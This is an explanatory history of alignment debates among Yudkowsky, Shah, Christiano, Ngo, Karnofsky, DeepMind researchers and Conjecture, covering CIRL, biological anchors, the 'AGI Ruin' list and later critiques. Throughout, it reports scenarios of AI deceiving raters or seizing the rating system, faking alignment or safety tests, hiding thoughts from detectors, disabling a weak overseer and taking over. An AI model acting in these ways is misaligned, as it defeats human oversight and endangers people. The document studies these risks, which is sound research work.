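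Shah and Yudkowsky spent much of the first two days on a misunderstanding. Shah brought up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI treats human behaviour as evidence about what people want. While it is unsure, it asks questions and avoids irreversible actions, which Shah took to be a kind of corrigibility. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI stops accepting corrections once it thinks it has learned enough, which is when people need to correct it if its way of learning was flawed. Shah had been thinking about how an AI could find the right goal, while Yudkowsky wanted a property that would let people survive giving it the wrong one.

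Shah had also misread Yudkowsky's claim that a plan can be dangerous in itself. He took it to cover any plan for building nanomachines, whoever made it. Yudkowsky meant that reading a plan gives people little protection if its maker has bad goals, because a clever enough AI would choose a plan that looked harmless.

Yudkowsky was unhappy that the log ended with Shah's question unanswered, so he added a reply in February 2022. He argued that training can produce an AI that pursues something other than what the training rewards, as long as the two coincide during training. His example was natural selection, which favored people who passed on their genes, yet people built Moon rockets without much concern for how many copies of those genes they left. He added that even perfect learning would be fatal, because human raters make systematic mistakes, and an AI that learned exactly what produces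 high ratings would learn that deceiving the raters or seizing control of the rating system also produces them.

Shah had already proposed having AI help people supervise AI as a remedy for mistaken ratings. In one version, called debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, who rewards the winner. Yudkowsky thought this would fail for a different reason. He doubted that a model trained only on text would learn to design anything new before some other kind of AI ended the world. Shah expected researchers to find a way for networks to spend more computation on harder questions, and they have since done so. His forecast about capabilities was good, but it does not show whether debate would keep a much more capable AI honest.

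Christiano and Shah also took failure seriously, but they did not think it had to kill everyone. In March 2022 a reader asked what would happen if an alignment method worked on weaker systems but failed on stronger ones. Christiano answered that such methods typically hold until the AI can outwit its overseers, and that he was sceptical of near misses in which it keeps most human values. But he gave roughly even odds that the AI would still care enough about people to leave them a tiny share of the universe. Shah gave a 65 percent chance that none of the alignment would carry over, and a 30 percent chance that much of it would but something would still go wrong, such as people keeping only Earth. Yudkowsky expected a failure to kill everyone, so they disagreed with him about both how likely failure was and how bad it would be.

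### Consistent stories and desirable features

Yudkowsky believed that people stayed optimistic by avoiding details. When asked how powerful an AI that helps with alignment would be, they imagined it designing nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it would be, they imagined it giving a mathematician a hint. Shah responded with specific tasks: an AI could describe in words what the parts of a network do, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky said these tools might reveal that an AI was planning to kill people, but would not show anyone how to make it stop. Shah concluded that vagueness was not the source of their disagreement, since they still disagreed after discussing specific tasks.

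Yudkowsky then said that, as a general principle, any consistent story about how an AI works inside gives a less optimistic forecast than freely combining desirable features does. He compared optimists to alchemists who hope that a single metal can have the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and the ability of flesh to heal. Shah did not see why this should be true of every consistent story. He saw himself as reasoning about what training selects for, not wishing for features. He thought one crux for him might be whether such arguments are more or less trustworthy than arguments about internal mechanisms.

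An invented example shows the error Yudkowsky had in mind. Suppose people need an AI that is powerful, easy to check and ready in time. Exactly one of three designs is feasible, and each is equally likely to be the one.

| Design | Powerful | Easy to check | Ready in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |

Each feature has a two-in-three chance, and any two of them can occur together. A forecaster who treats them as independent multiplies the three probabilities and gets about a 30 percent chance of all three, when the true chance is zero. The forecaster would discover the mistake by trying to describe a design with all three features, but not by comparing the features in pairs.

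Multiplying the probabilities can also give too low an answer. If two of the designs had all three features and the third had none, the true chance would be 67 percent, but multiplying would still give 30 percent. Shah made this point in the open discussion that MIRI held on LessWrong in March 2022. For example, half of all whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four. Multiplying gives one in eight for numbers that are both, but the correct answer is one in four, since every number divisible by four is even.

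The LessWrong user Vaniver replied with the example of cultured meat. Larger bioreactors do better on some requirements and smaller ones on others, yet forecasters assumed improvement on all of them at once. Shah answered with the example of the video game Dota. People had expected that a program would need many separate abilities to win, including long-range planning, teamwork and coping with hidden information, and they thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would have them all. But OpenAI Five learned to win with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and a few adjustments.

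Vaniver thought people searching for a solution would still err towards optimism, because each added requirement can only shrink the set of designs that qualify. Shah agreed that searching can mislead. Someone might think of ten alignment schemes and give each a 10 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 65 percent if the schemes are independent, but only 10 percent if they all depend on the same fact about the world. Shah said he did not make the mistake of treating dependent schemes as independent.

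Yudkowsky's principle is a useful check on a plan, but it is little help in estimating the probability of disaster. Shah observed that anyone who freely combines the most hopeful features will put that probability near zero, and his own estimate was already far higher.

### Mainline or distribution

Vaniver had opened the March discussion by asking about a difference in style. To Vaniver, Yudkowsky seemed to speak from his mainline, the detailed course of events he considered most likely. Other people seemed to say things that were merely not absurd, and Ngo had appeared to offer optimistic possibilities just to balance Yudkowsky's pessimism. Vaniver wondered whether the others lacked an equally coherent picture of the world or were only less interested in showing it.

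Christiano replied that he had a complete picture, a broad distribution over possible worlds. He thought it covered more questions than Yudkowsky's did, though its answers were probabilities. He did not think a "mainline" was a good way to describe the future except in unusual cases, and he thought neat stories that fit everything usually work badly, often even in hindsight. He said he forecast by imagining random samples of the future and starting again with new ones when he noticed an inconsistency.

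Shah was puzzled that anyone would treat a mainline as an ideal. An ideal reasoner keeps many hypotheses and adjusts their weights as evidence comes in, whereas a mainline seemed to him to mean keeping only one. He had a mainline about whether rain would wet the pavement, but saw no reason to have one about something as uncertain as the future of AI. He admitted that nobody can add up probabilities over every possible world, so he tried to approximate this by working out a few worlds in detail and checking his numbers against them.

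Soares answered that the complaint was about consistency. Someone who thinks about even numbers and odd numbers separately may come to believe they can picture a number that is both. Showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd does not help, because the person has to produce one number with both properties. Soares said almost nobody did the equivalent for hopeful futures, and asked Shah to describe one to Yudkowsky in full. Another participant explained that the example need not be probable, because it only has to show that the assumptions are compatible.

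Much of the dispute disappeared once it was put this way. Shah agreed that the technique was very useful. Vaniver defined a mainline more loosely, as the scenario with more weight than any other, and Shah said he had sometimes been speaking from a mainline in that sense. When another reader asked for a detailed story in which things go well, Shah posted one he had written a couple of years earlier. Someone objected that the story's tools for inspecting AI might reveal a plan to kill everyone without offering a way to fix the problem, and Shah agreed that the story did not address this. The story's detail had helped by exposing this step, which Yudkowsky had also attacked.

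Christiano traced the remaining disagreement to Yudkowsky's belief in strong regularities that hold across all plausible worlds. A hopeful scenario that broke one of these regularities looked wrong to Yudkowsky, but to someone who did not share his belief, it was unlikely only in the way that every detailed scenario is. They would have to argue about the regularity itself, because asking both people for their mainline forecasts would not settle the disagreement.

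### Ngo's proposal to inhabit the other view

Ngo had reached a similar diagnosis in November. He thought that his talks with Yudkowsky, like the 2008 debate, had run into different attitudes to high-level abstractions, and that these differences were hard to pin down, let alone resolve. He wrote that the talks had moved him about 15 percent of the way towards Yudkowsky's position.

In the comments, Yudkowsky told Ngo that he was holding consequentialism to the wrong standard. He said people don't expect calculus to make impressive predictions by itself; they check whether the planets move in the way a particular calculation assumes. Ngo answered that he first had to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything. As an example of a theory he thought was too loosely defined to make reliable predictions, he mentioned the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity. He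 would have preferred to hear Yudkowsky's whole idea, but it was so difficult to explain that he asked for successful predictions instead.

Ngo proposed that people stop debating Yudkowsky's view and try to reason from within it until they could rederive his conclusions, then look for new explanations that led to clearer cruxes. Shah had done something like this on 7 November, when Soares asked him to say what would still be hard if the plan was for an AI to work out what people really want. Shah answered that developers cannot put that goal directly into training, and that even if they could, the AI might learn something that only resembled it. He added that networks are opaque, companies are racing and there may be little time. Soares called this passable, though it left out the danger of a fatal first mistake.

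Shah could now state most of the view but still did not hold it. He agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving each of these problems, but not that leaving one unsolved meant almost certain death. Yudkowsky replied that rockets explode unless engineers get every part right, and that people who work with powerful forces should expect most surprises to be bad. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as their ideas failed. They could not agree on terms, because the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would kill everyone.

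The exercise did produce a clearer candidate for a crux, which was how much people can learn about AI they cannot control from experiments on AI they can. Shah expected to learn a good deal. Yudkowsky agreed that early failures provide some information, but cited the Dartmouth researchers of the 1950s, who had hoped to make major progress on AI in one summer. They learned from failing that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it. Researchers can partly test how well such lessons transfer by using results from small models to predict how an alignment method will work on larger ones, although no such test covers systems that could overpower their makers.

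### Biological anchors as a date or a bound

In December 2021 Yudkowsky had a related dispute with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, about how to read a forecast by Cotra. *Biological Anchors*, another essay on Astral Codex Ten, recounts that Open Philanthropy asked her in 2020 to report on when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a network comparable to the brain, and then when falling prices and growing budgets would make that affordable. The amounts of computation she used for comparison ranged from what one brain performs while growing up to what all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Her median date for human-level AI was about 2050.

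Yudkowsky objected that evolution and human researchers arrive at intelligence in such different ways that the amount of computation one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He thought nobody could know how much computation AGI needs before knowing how to build it. He also worried that a long, careful report would lead people to trust numbers they had no good reason to trust.

Karnofsky replied on 23 December, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report did not make. The report did not assume that AGI would come from current deep learning, and he read its result as a soft upper bound. If training at the scale it described would probably work, he argued, AGI was unlikely to arrive much later, but a better method could bring it much sooner. People who already expected AGI soon for other reasons therefore did not need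 to change their minds. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed that the method had most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him, but he still found it useful.

Whether Cotra's estimate is read as a forecast or an upper bound affects which errors matter. Suppose affordable computation grows tenfold every four years. If her estimate is a thousand times too high, her date is twelve years late, which is a serious mistake in a forecast but not a mistake in an upper bound. If it is a thousand times too low, it fails as both. A route to AGI that needs less computation is therefore no objection to Karnofsky's upper-bound reading. To counter it, Yudkowsky had to argue that even training on the estimated scale might not work. He also rejected the idea of a soft upper bound, so the dispute involved a real disagreement as well as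 a misreading.

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, and AI has advanced quickly since. If that pace continues, 2050 will prove too late as a central estimate. Karnofsky's bound would still hold if AGI arrived early, and would be wrong only if the computation became affordable and AGI still did not appear.

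## Point-by-point replies to Yudkowsky's 2022 list and the 2025 book

Yudkowsky's case was scattered across several long chat logs from the 2021 conversations, so anyone who wanted to dispute it had to piece it together first. On 5 June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong, with 43 numbered claims about why AGI is likely to kill everyone. He explained that he had tried and failed several times to write an organised version, because readers have different ideas about how people might survive and each wants a different one answered first. The numbering made it easy to reply to one claim at a time. Christiano posted a reply two weeks later, and eight members of DeepMind's alignment team had rated the list by August.

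Yudkowsky was openly despairing by the time he published the list. On 1 April 2022 he had announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He published the list because it seemed slightly more dignified than publishing nothing.

### What the list claims

Yudkowsky began his 2022 list by saying he would accept any method that produced an AGI able to perform a pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. His critics therefore could not answer that he was demanding perfection or proof.

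Points 1 to 9 of the 2022 list mostly restate the argument from pivotal acts that Yudkowsky had given Ngo in pieces. He added that a very weak AI is safe the way a sponge is safe, but that building one does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

In points 10 to 36, on the technical problem, Yudkowsky argued that developers can only train and test an AI where its mistakes are survivable, but its alignment has to hold where they are not. Some problems may first appear under those dangerous conditions. His example was an AI that starts to look more aligned than it is in order to deceive its developers. If this deception begins after about half of the other problems have appeared, the rest will first arise in an AI that is already hiding things. He also expected that rapid gains in capability would break many safeguards at once. As an analogy, he argued that people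 kept having many children long after they invented farming, and then contraception arrived in a burst with much other new technology.

In point 21, Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer to Shah's November 2021 question of why an AI's abilities should carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour. He argued that an AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects whatever caused them, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits the training examples and differs from what people want elsewhere. He thought corrigibility was less hopeless than teaching an AI everything people really want, but still unworkable, because it contradicts what the AI learns from everything else. He compared it to training a system on arithmetic until it learns the general rules, then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems, but he expected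 it to fail on new ones.

Yudkowsky expected little help from tools that read an AI's thoughts. He argued that if developers train an AI against a detector of harmful thoughts, the AI will partly learn to have fewer of them and partly learn to have ones that are harder to detect.

The last seven points are about people. Yudkowsky wrote that AI safety researchers mostly chose problems where they could appear to succeed, that nobody had a plan, and that only someone who could have written the list unprompted was his peer.

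### Christiano's agreements and disagreements

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and he stated most of the disagreements without argument. The agreements may surprise readers who think of him as the optimist. He wrote that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that there might be no agreed warning beforehand. He expected AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable within years, possibly months. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, but the response to COVID lowered his confidence. One reader later cited the post to correct people who thought the debate was between a united safety camp and optimists.

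Four of Christiano's disagreements bear most directly on whether disaster is nearly certain. The first concerns what Yudkowsky called the first critical try: once an AI can kill everyone, a failed alignment method leaves nobody to improve it. Christiano accepted this, but thought Yudkowsky often treated it as meaning that people can learn nothing from earlier failures. He said researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding networks that they could not yet meet, and open theoretical questions. They lacked pressure to finish the work, because companies could build valuable products without it. Christiano concluded that this made the institutional problem vastly harder, but the scientific problem not much harder.

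His criticism is only partly fair to the list, since Yudkowsky wrote in point 3 that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. The dispute is about whether that information covers the lethal problems. Christiano argued that researchers could study deception in advance. If they failed to solve it, they would die regardless of other problems, and if they solved it, they could then study the problems it had been hiding. This is a good reply if those problems appear while the AI is still weak enough to correct.

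Christiano also denied that alignment would have to survive one enormous jump from safe training to dangerous use. He expected developers to keep training their systems as the systems gradually became more intelligent, so each step would be small. For the same reason, he preferred to compare training to animal breeding rather than to natural selection, as Yudkowsky had. He thought breeding people for friendliness and corrigibility might work until far beyond present human abilities, if the smartest of the friendly ones ran the programme carefully. Unlike evolution, breeders can deliberately select against a bad trait, but only if they can see it, which is why Yudkowsky stressed deception.

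Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much AI could help with alignment research, a question Ngo had called a crux. Christiano expected AI to suggest ideas, find flaws in them and propose changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could do that, he thought, it could also greatly speed up alignment work, though he granted that this would not eliminate the problem.

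Christiano's argument shows that faster AI research need not leave alignment further behind, but alignment catches up only if AI speeds it up more than everything else, or if people use AI's help to slow the rest down. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at today's pace and dangerous AI is five years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment needs five years and people have two and a half, so half the remaining work is unfinished when dangerous AI arrives, just as it would be without the speedup.

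AI help with alignment research is worth little if people cannot tell good research from bad. Yudkowsky claimed in point 30 that no AI output could both save the world and be simple enough for people to check. Christiano replied that in almost every field of research, checking is much easier than producing. This is true of work by honest colleagues, but Yudkowsky was thinking of an author who is trying to fool the reader, and experience of ordinary research is weaker evidence about that case.

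Christiano added that this objection, like most of the others, was not part of his central hopes for alignment. His research assumed that nearly everything would go wrong, but he thought much of the chance of survival came from easier cases, where any of several hopes might be enough. So the number of his disagreements does not show how much his optimism depends on any one of them.

Christiano thought many of Yudkowsky's considerations were good, but his general complaint was that the assertions were much stronger than the arguments for them. He also thought much of the list rested on intuitions that Yudkowsky considered well tested. If they were, Christiano argued, they should produce better forecasts than other people's, and he repeated his offer to compare predictions. Readers cannot tell from a list of claims where such intuitions come from. Ngo had been able to ask Yudkowsky directly,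 though the answer had not satisfied him.

### Eight opinions from DeepMind

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind collected her colleagues' views in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Eight of the team's members rated their agreement with each point on Yudkowsky's list and added anonymous comments. They agreed most with 9 points, disagreed most with 4, and were most divided on 16. The table sorts these points by the three parts of the list.

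| Part of the list | Points | Most agreement | Most disagreement | Most controversial | Not singled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy (1–9) | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Technical problems (10–36) | 27 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| The field and the world (37–43) | 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The team largely accepted that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that training a system on a goal does not reliably instil that goal, and that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning. They rejected the need for a pivotal act, meaning a single drastic move by a small group. They agreed that somebody had to end the period of greatest risk, but thought regulation, demonstrations of danger and cooperation between laboratories might achieve this. They also rejected the claims that researchers must think of all the arguments themselves and that a surviving world would already have a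 plan.

They split over whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI, whether limited AI could help it do so, and whether abilities generalise further than alignment. Krakovna drew seven cruxes from the disputed points. One was whether AI would become useful for alignment or cooperation before it became capable of advanced deception, the question that also divided Christiano and Yudkowsky.

People often agreed with a point without agreeing that it added much to the risk. All four who commented on point 26 mostly agreed that discovering an AI's plan to kill everyone does not show how to build an AI without such a plan. Three added that the discovery would still be very useful, and the fourth hoped that the tools used to discover the plan would also prevent such an AI from arising during training. On corrigibility, some agreed with Yudkowsky's statement but thought developers could avoid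 building AI that was consequentialist enough for it to matter. Krakovna acknowledged that agreement was ambiguous and wrote that asking for two scores would have been better, one for whether a point was true and one for how much it added to the risk.

The anonymity also limits what readers can learn from the tables. Each point's ratings are listed in order from agreement to disagreement, so a column does not represent one person. Readers can see that people split over points 4 and 5, but not whether the same people rejected both. They therefore can't tell whether the eight researchers had dozens of separate disagreements or a few deep ones that affected many points.

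The DeepMind team's tabulation covered every point, including several that nobody in 2021 had discussed at length, whereas Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent most of their chats on two steps of the argument. The team also found a good deal of common ground. More than a year later, Krakovna thought that deceptive abilities were so far lagging a little behind usefulness for alignment, and that language models were surprisingly unlike consequentialists for their level of ability. She had hoped other groups would run the same survey, but as far as she knew, none had.

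### The book and its critics

People who shared Yudkowsky's view also found the list awkward to use. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) reduced the case to ten points because the list was long and focused more on technical problems than on the basics. The first point was that AGI able to do science would vastly outperform people immediately or very quickly, so the case still began with the claim about speed that Christiano disputed.

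Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, for the general public. Its thesis, quoted in a LessWrong *Book Review*, is that if anybody builds superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book explains the danger, tells a fictional story of an AI takeover, and calls for a worldwide halt. In 2022 Yudkowsky had written that restraint by the leading companies would only delay disaster unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. In the book, he and Soares asked governments to stop that progress.

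The call for a halt added a dispute about strategy. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten contrasts MIRI with incrementalists, who think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with industry, universities and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious wording and might respond to a plain statement of the case. Both sides believe what they say and also think their own message is better publicity.

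The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book, and *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) defended it. It argued that it was hard to be more than 90 percent confident that everything necessary would go right in a race to superintelligence, which left at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book did not argue for a 10 percent chance of ruin, and that he had not been arguing against one. He also rejected the charge that he wanted humanity to rely on a single plan. He favoured trying many approaches at once, and thought the charge fit the book better.

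Part of this exchange concerns how separate claims combine. If a disaster requires five independent events, each 80 percent likely, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If survival instead requires five independent safeguards to work, each 80 percent likely to do so, the probability of disaster is about 67 percent. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky on every item and still reach either answer, depending on whether the items are steps that must all occur or obstacles that are each enough to cause disaster. His list contains both kinds. Christiano had complained that one of Yudkowsky's arguments, against having AIs check one another, needed two claims to be true and that Yudkowsky moved back and forth between them.

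The disagreement about the default outcome also persisted. Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI ends up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but he thought the existing arguments made this plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it. He held much the same position when he talked to Yudkowsky in 2021.

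### Grading the list in 2026

In April 2026 the LessWrong user lc went through the 2022 list in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, comparing it with how AI had developed since. Commenters argued about whether lc's verdicts were right and, quite often, about what Yudkowsky had meant.

The longest argument concerned point 8, where Yudkowsky repeated his analogy of red and blue cars. According to lc, the analogy had proved wrong in the way that mattered, because companies were spending billions of dollars to train models in particular skills, and the models improved much faster at those skills than at others. Companies could therefore, lc argued, train a model to study other models' internals or catch them cheating without teaching it to manipulate people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that specialised training could push a model only slightly ahead of its general level, and that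 models trained to be good software engineers also became good lawyers. He added that models were much better at software and AI research than at the conceptual work that alignment needs, since companies train for what is profitable and easy to grade.

Another commenter disagreed, saying that automated research had already produced stronger published results in safety than in capabilities, partly because safety experiments often need less computing power. Someone replied that these results were not typical of the work needed to align a superintelligence. The commenters could now cite examples in the dispute over Christiano's 2022 claim, but they disagreed about which ones counted. Nobody in the thread had figures for how much training on one skill improves others, though lc was sure the companies had measured it.

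lc also argued that because progress is gradual, an alignment method for GPT-3 doesn't need to work on GPT-5.4. Developers only have to manage the step from each model to the next. A critic replied that danger may not increase in proportion to ability. It could stay near zero through many small improvements and then rise steeply, so that one model passes every safety test and the next, only slightly more capable, fakes the tests and escapes. Gradual progress therefore helps only if each model gives some warning about the next. This objection is harder to answer than Yudkowsky's original point about sharp gains because it doesn't depend on a sudden leap in intelligence.

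Christiano may have moved towards Yudkowsky on takeoff speed. A commenter who had talked to him a few days earlier reported that he now gave only a 40 percent chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition. His 2018 essay had implied about 70 percent, since it gave a fast takeoff about 30 percent. The report is second-hand, and a takeoff can fail Christiano's economic test for a slow takeoff without resembling the one Yudkowsky described in 2008. Another commenter, who had agreed with Christiano in 2022, had never ruled out fast growth but had found it completely implausible that a single AI would improve itself within days or months before anything comparable existed.

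On interpretability, lc regretted having to grade such general statements and wished Yudkowsky had named a level of understanding that researchers would never reach. A reader pointed to a prediction market that Yudkowsky had set up in September 2022. It resolves yes if, by the end of 2026, people understand any useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky had bet the probability down to 25 percent. The market has a date, but the reader noted that the bet could also mean Yudkowsky expected the patterns to be simple and familiar, which was probably not his view.

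## The Conjecture discussions and Soares's case against long debates

In late 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, tried to repeat the success of MIRI's 2021 conversations with a wider group. It invited independent researchers and people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and two grant-makers to debate its staff in writing. Miotti (2023), in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*, explained that people and organisations would have to coordinate as AI advanced, and would need to know one another's positions to do so.

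### Four discussions, two transcripts

Each pair first agreed on topics, with "How hard is alignment?" as the default. They then discussed them by text for about two hours in a private Slack channel. When possible, a moderator helped them find cruxes and keep the discussion moving. Participants could clarify what they had said, remove anything sensitive or veto publication. Conjecture offered the veto because people at AI companies expected their managers and press officers to scrutinise anything they said in public.

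The four outside participants were Christiano, Shah, the independent researcher John Wentworth and someone from OpenAI. OpenAI strongly advised its employee not to publish, so Conjecture withheld that discussion. Conjecture had said the Wentworth discussion would appear shortly, but Miotti's page for the series lists only those with Christiano and Shah.

Conjecture also reported that many people had wanted to take part until their organisations refused to let them share their positions. When a reader asked for details, it admitted that it had over-generalised. It said that people at MIRI and the two grant-makers had not been interested at the time, while Anthropic was very strict about public statements. Shah said that DeepMind had not discouraged him from talking about AI risk, and that his transcript was late because it still needed editing. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic were the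 employers that kept arguments private.

Conjecture then paused the series. The discussions had taken a lot of time to arrange, and the refusals were disappointing, but participants and moderators had enjoyed the discussions and found them valuable. Conjecture did not claim that anyone had changed their mind, but it expected even a few transcripts to improve public understanding of the cruxes. It thought it had lacked the standing to attract more people and hoped somebody better known would try.

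### Alfour's three premises

*Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* contains a summary and transcript of the discussion on 11 December 2022 between Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture. Alfour was pessimistic because he thought developers were in a race to the bottom, alignment was hard in ways that people handle badly, and the race left little time to get better at it.

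Christiano asked whether "race to the bottom" meant that companies would spend little on alignment or that they would refuse to slow down. He expected them to put 5 to 50 percent of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risk looked. He thought concern about the risk would delay AI by three to six months if the danger was significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. Alfour agreed about the delays but expected companies to spend only 1 to 5 percent. He cared more about whether the money would achieve anything, because funders find it very hard to recognise good alignment work.

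Christiano pointed out that this had little to do with a race, since a company could spend 30 percent of its resources on alignment and waste it all. He predicted that, whatever companies spent, Alfour would say it was not going to real alignment work. Alfour said he had been trying to make that point. Alfour's first premise therefore depended largely on his second.

Alfour compared alignment to psychology, sociology and philosophy, where people struggle to break big concepts into workable parts because they get little numerical feedback. He also worried that a safety method that worked in the laboratory might fail after a "phase shift", by which he meant a change in how an AI represents its knowledge, beliefs or values.

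Christiano disagreed most firmly about feedback, because he thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward in ways its developers did not intend, and measure whether their remedies worked. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue its own aims later, but he thought it more likely than not that researchers could study it in the same way if it arose. He accepted that laboratory failures alarm people less than real-world ones, and that deception might not appear in the laboratory at all.

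Alfour gave two examples of phase shifts. An AI might begin to store information outside itself, where tools for inspecting its network would miss it. Or, as Yudkowsky had also warned, training an AI against a detector of forbidden thoughts might teach it to hide them. Christiano thought developers would probably avoid that kind of training, and that researchers could easily test its effects beforehand. He asked why the change should come only when AI was already dangerous. Alfour replied that it might come somewhat earlier but still too late to study, and that it might itself cause the catastrophe. They ran out of time before Alfour could explain why researchers couldn't reproduce the change in advance.

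The two men never discussed the third premise separately. Christiano's figures partly support it, since he thought delays of more than a year or two would run into institutional, political and social obstacles. But how much a year or two would help depends on how hard alignment is, so this premise also depends on the second.

### The planner, the supervisor and the larger system

Much of the discussion concerned Christiano's hope that AI could help people supervise AI. In the simplest version, one network has two outputs: a planner that proposes actions, and a supervisor that answers questions about their effects, such as whether turning on a machine will cool the room. A person scores both the actions and the answers with the supervisor's help. If every action that the planner knows people would reject on reflection gets a low score, training should favour a planner that tries to act well.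 Christiano thought this would most likely fail because the scores were not good enough or because the planner was deceptively aligned.

Alfour imagined a planner overseen by a supervisor that could judge plans reaching one day ahead. In his scenario, the planner learns to plan years ahead and proposes something harmful, which the supervisor and the humans approve. Christiano asked how the planner had learned this, because the same mechanism might also improve the supervisor. Alfour suggested that the planner might search the internet for teaching techniques and find one that worked after nine had failed. Christiano answered that the supervisor would learn from the same experiments. Alfour still had to explain why only the planner improved and why it would want to disempower anyone.

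A supervisor with access to the same data as the planner may still not use everything the planner knows. In his reply to Alfour, Christiano said that his own work focused on this case, where the planner implicitly understands something about a plan but the supervisor leaves it out of its answers. The reply made the problem more specific but did not solve it.

Alfour then raised the concern that an AI aligned in Christiano's narrow sense may still become part of a larger unaligned system, made up of the AI, its tools and its surroundings. The summary lists this concern first among the cruxes. Christiano called Alfour's argument "buck-passing". He argued that if the first AI is hard to align only because it will build or join a second system that is hard to align, somebody still has to explain why the second system is hard to align.

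Alfour answered that writing, markets and states had changed what people pursued in the past, and that he expected AI to go through similar changes much faster. Christiano replied that AIs would also get faster at dealing with the changes, so to justify his pessimism, Alfour would need to show that AIs would change quickly in ways they were trying to avoid, without getting similarly better at preventing it. Alfour agreed that he needed to show this, but they didn't get to it in the roughly half an hour they had left.

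Christiano broadly agreed that training on human ratings, adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make an AI fail) and tools for reading an AI's internals would not help with this risk. He also conceded that an AI working with something as simple as pencil and paper could in principle disempower everyone without representing that fact anywhere in its network.

The larger system was a crux for Alfour, but probably not a double crux. Christiano could accept that such systems might drift away from human aims and still be hopeful, because he expected well-aligned AIs to handle the drift better than people would. A better candidate for a double crux is whether those AIs could correct the drift as fast as it happened. AI agents now keep notes in files and use other programs, so researchers can study some of this in working systems.

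In the last twenty minutes, Alfour asked what evidence would persuade companies to slow down. Christiano described an experiment with a deliberately weak overseer, in which an AI behaves well while the overseer can correct it, then disables the overseer as soon as it can, without any failed attempts first. He thought this result, together with tests showing that a real coup was possible but unlikely, would convince the leading companies. Alfour expected people to dismiss a laboratory result because the system already in use seemed safe. Christiano agreed that people would be unmoved at the time, since existing AI could not plausibly carry out a coup.

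The summary misleadingly says that Christiano expected warning shots such as failed coup attempts. In the transcript, he says that failed takeovers are not that likely. He expected lesser failures that people would recognise as similar, and relied mainly on the experiments.

### Shah and Leahy

Shah and Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, also held their discussion in December 2022, but it did not appear on LessWrong until 1 May 2023, as *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (Jimenez, 2023). Leahy expected AI to improve suddenly once it was intelligent enough to use new ways of improving itself, and feared that its good behaviour would not survive the change. Shah repeatedly said he broadly agreed. When the moderator asked how likely AI was to escape control and disempower humanity, Leahy said 90 percent and Shah said less likely than not. The moderator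 remarked that they had agreed on most points so far and still reached very different numbers.

They did find two differences. Shah thought at least a year would pass between an AI that pursued goals as coherently as a person and one that could take over the world, while Leahy was less confident of such a gap. They also had different standards for progress. Leahy used the example of a language model that sometimes outputs "lilac" when it should output "violet", and wanted a method that would guarantee the right word even in cases nobody had checked. Shah thought it was enough for now if developers could correct a model that behaved badly when it was capable of behaving well. Researchers had hardly started by Leahy's standard but were doing reasonably well by Shah's, so an experiment that encouraged Shah could worry Leahy.

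### Soares's evidence

Soares had already given up on this kind of conversation as a way to reach agreement. In *Hashing out long-standing disagreements seems low-value to me* (2023), he recalled that when he joined the field almost ten years earlier, he had hoped people could shut themselves in a room until they agreed. He estimated that he had spent roughly 100 hours (between 50 and 200) trying to reach agreement with Christiano. He had spent perhaps 40 hours with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson, all of whom had worked at Open Philanthropy. These estimates, which include time spent reading and writing blog posts, add up to about five working weeks.

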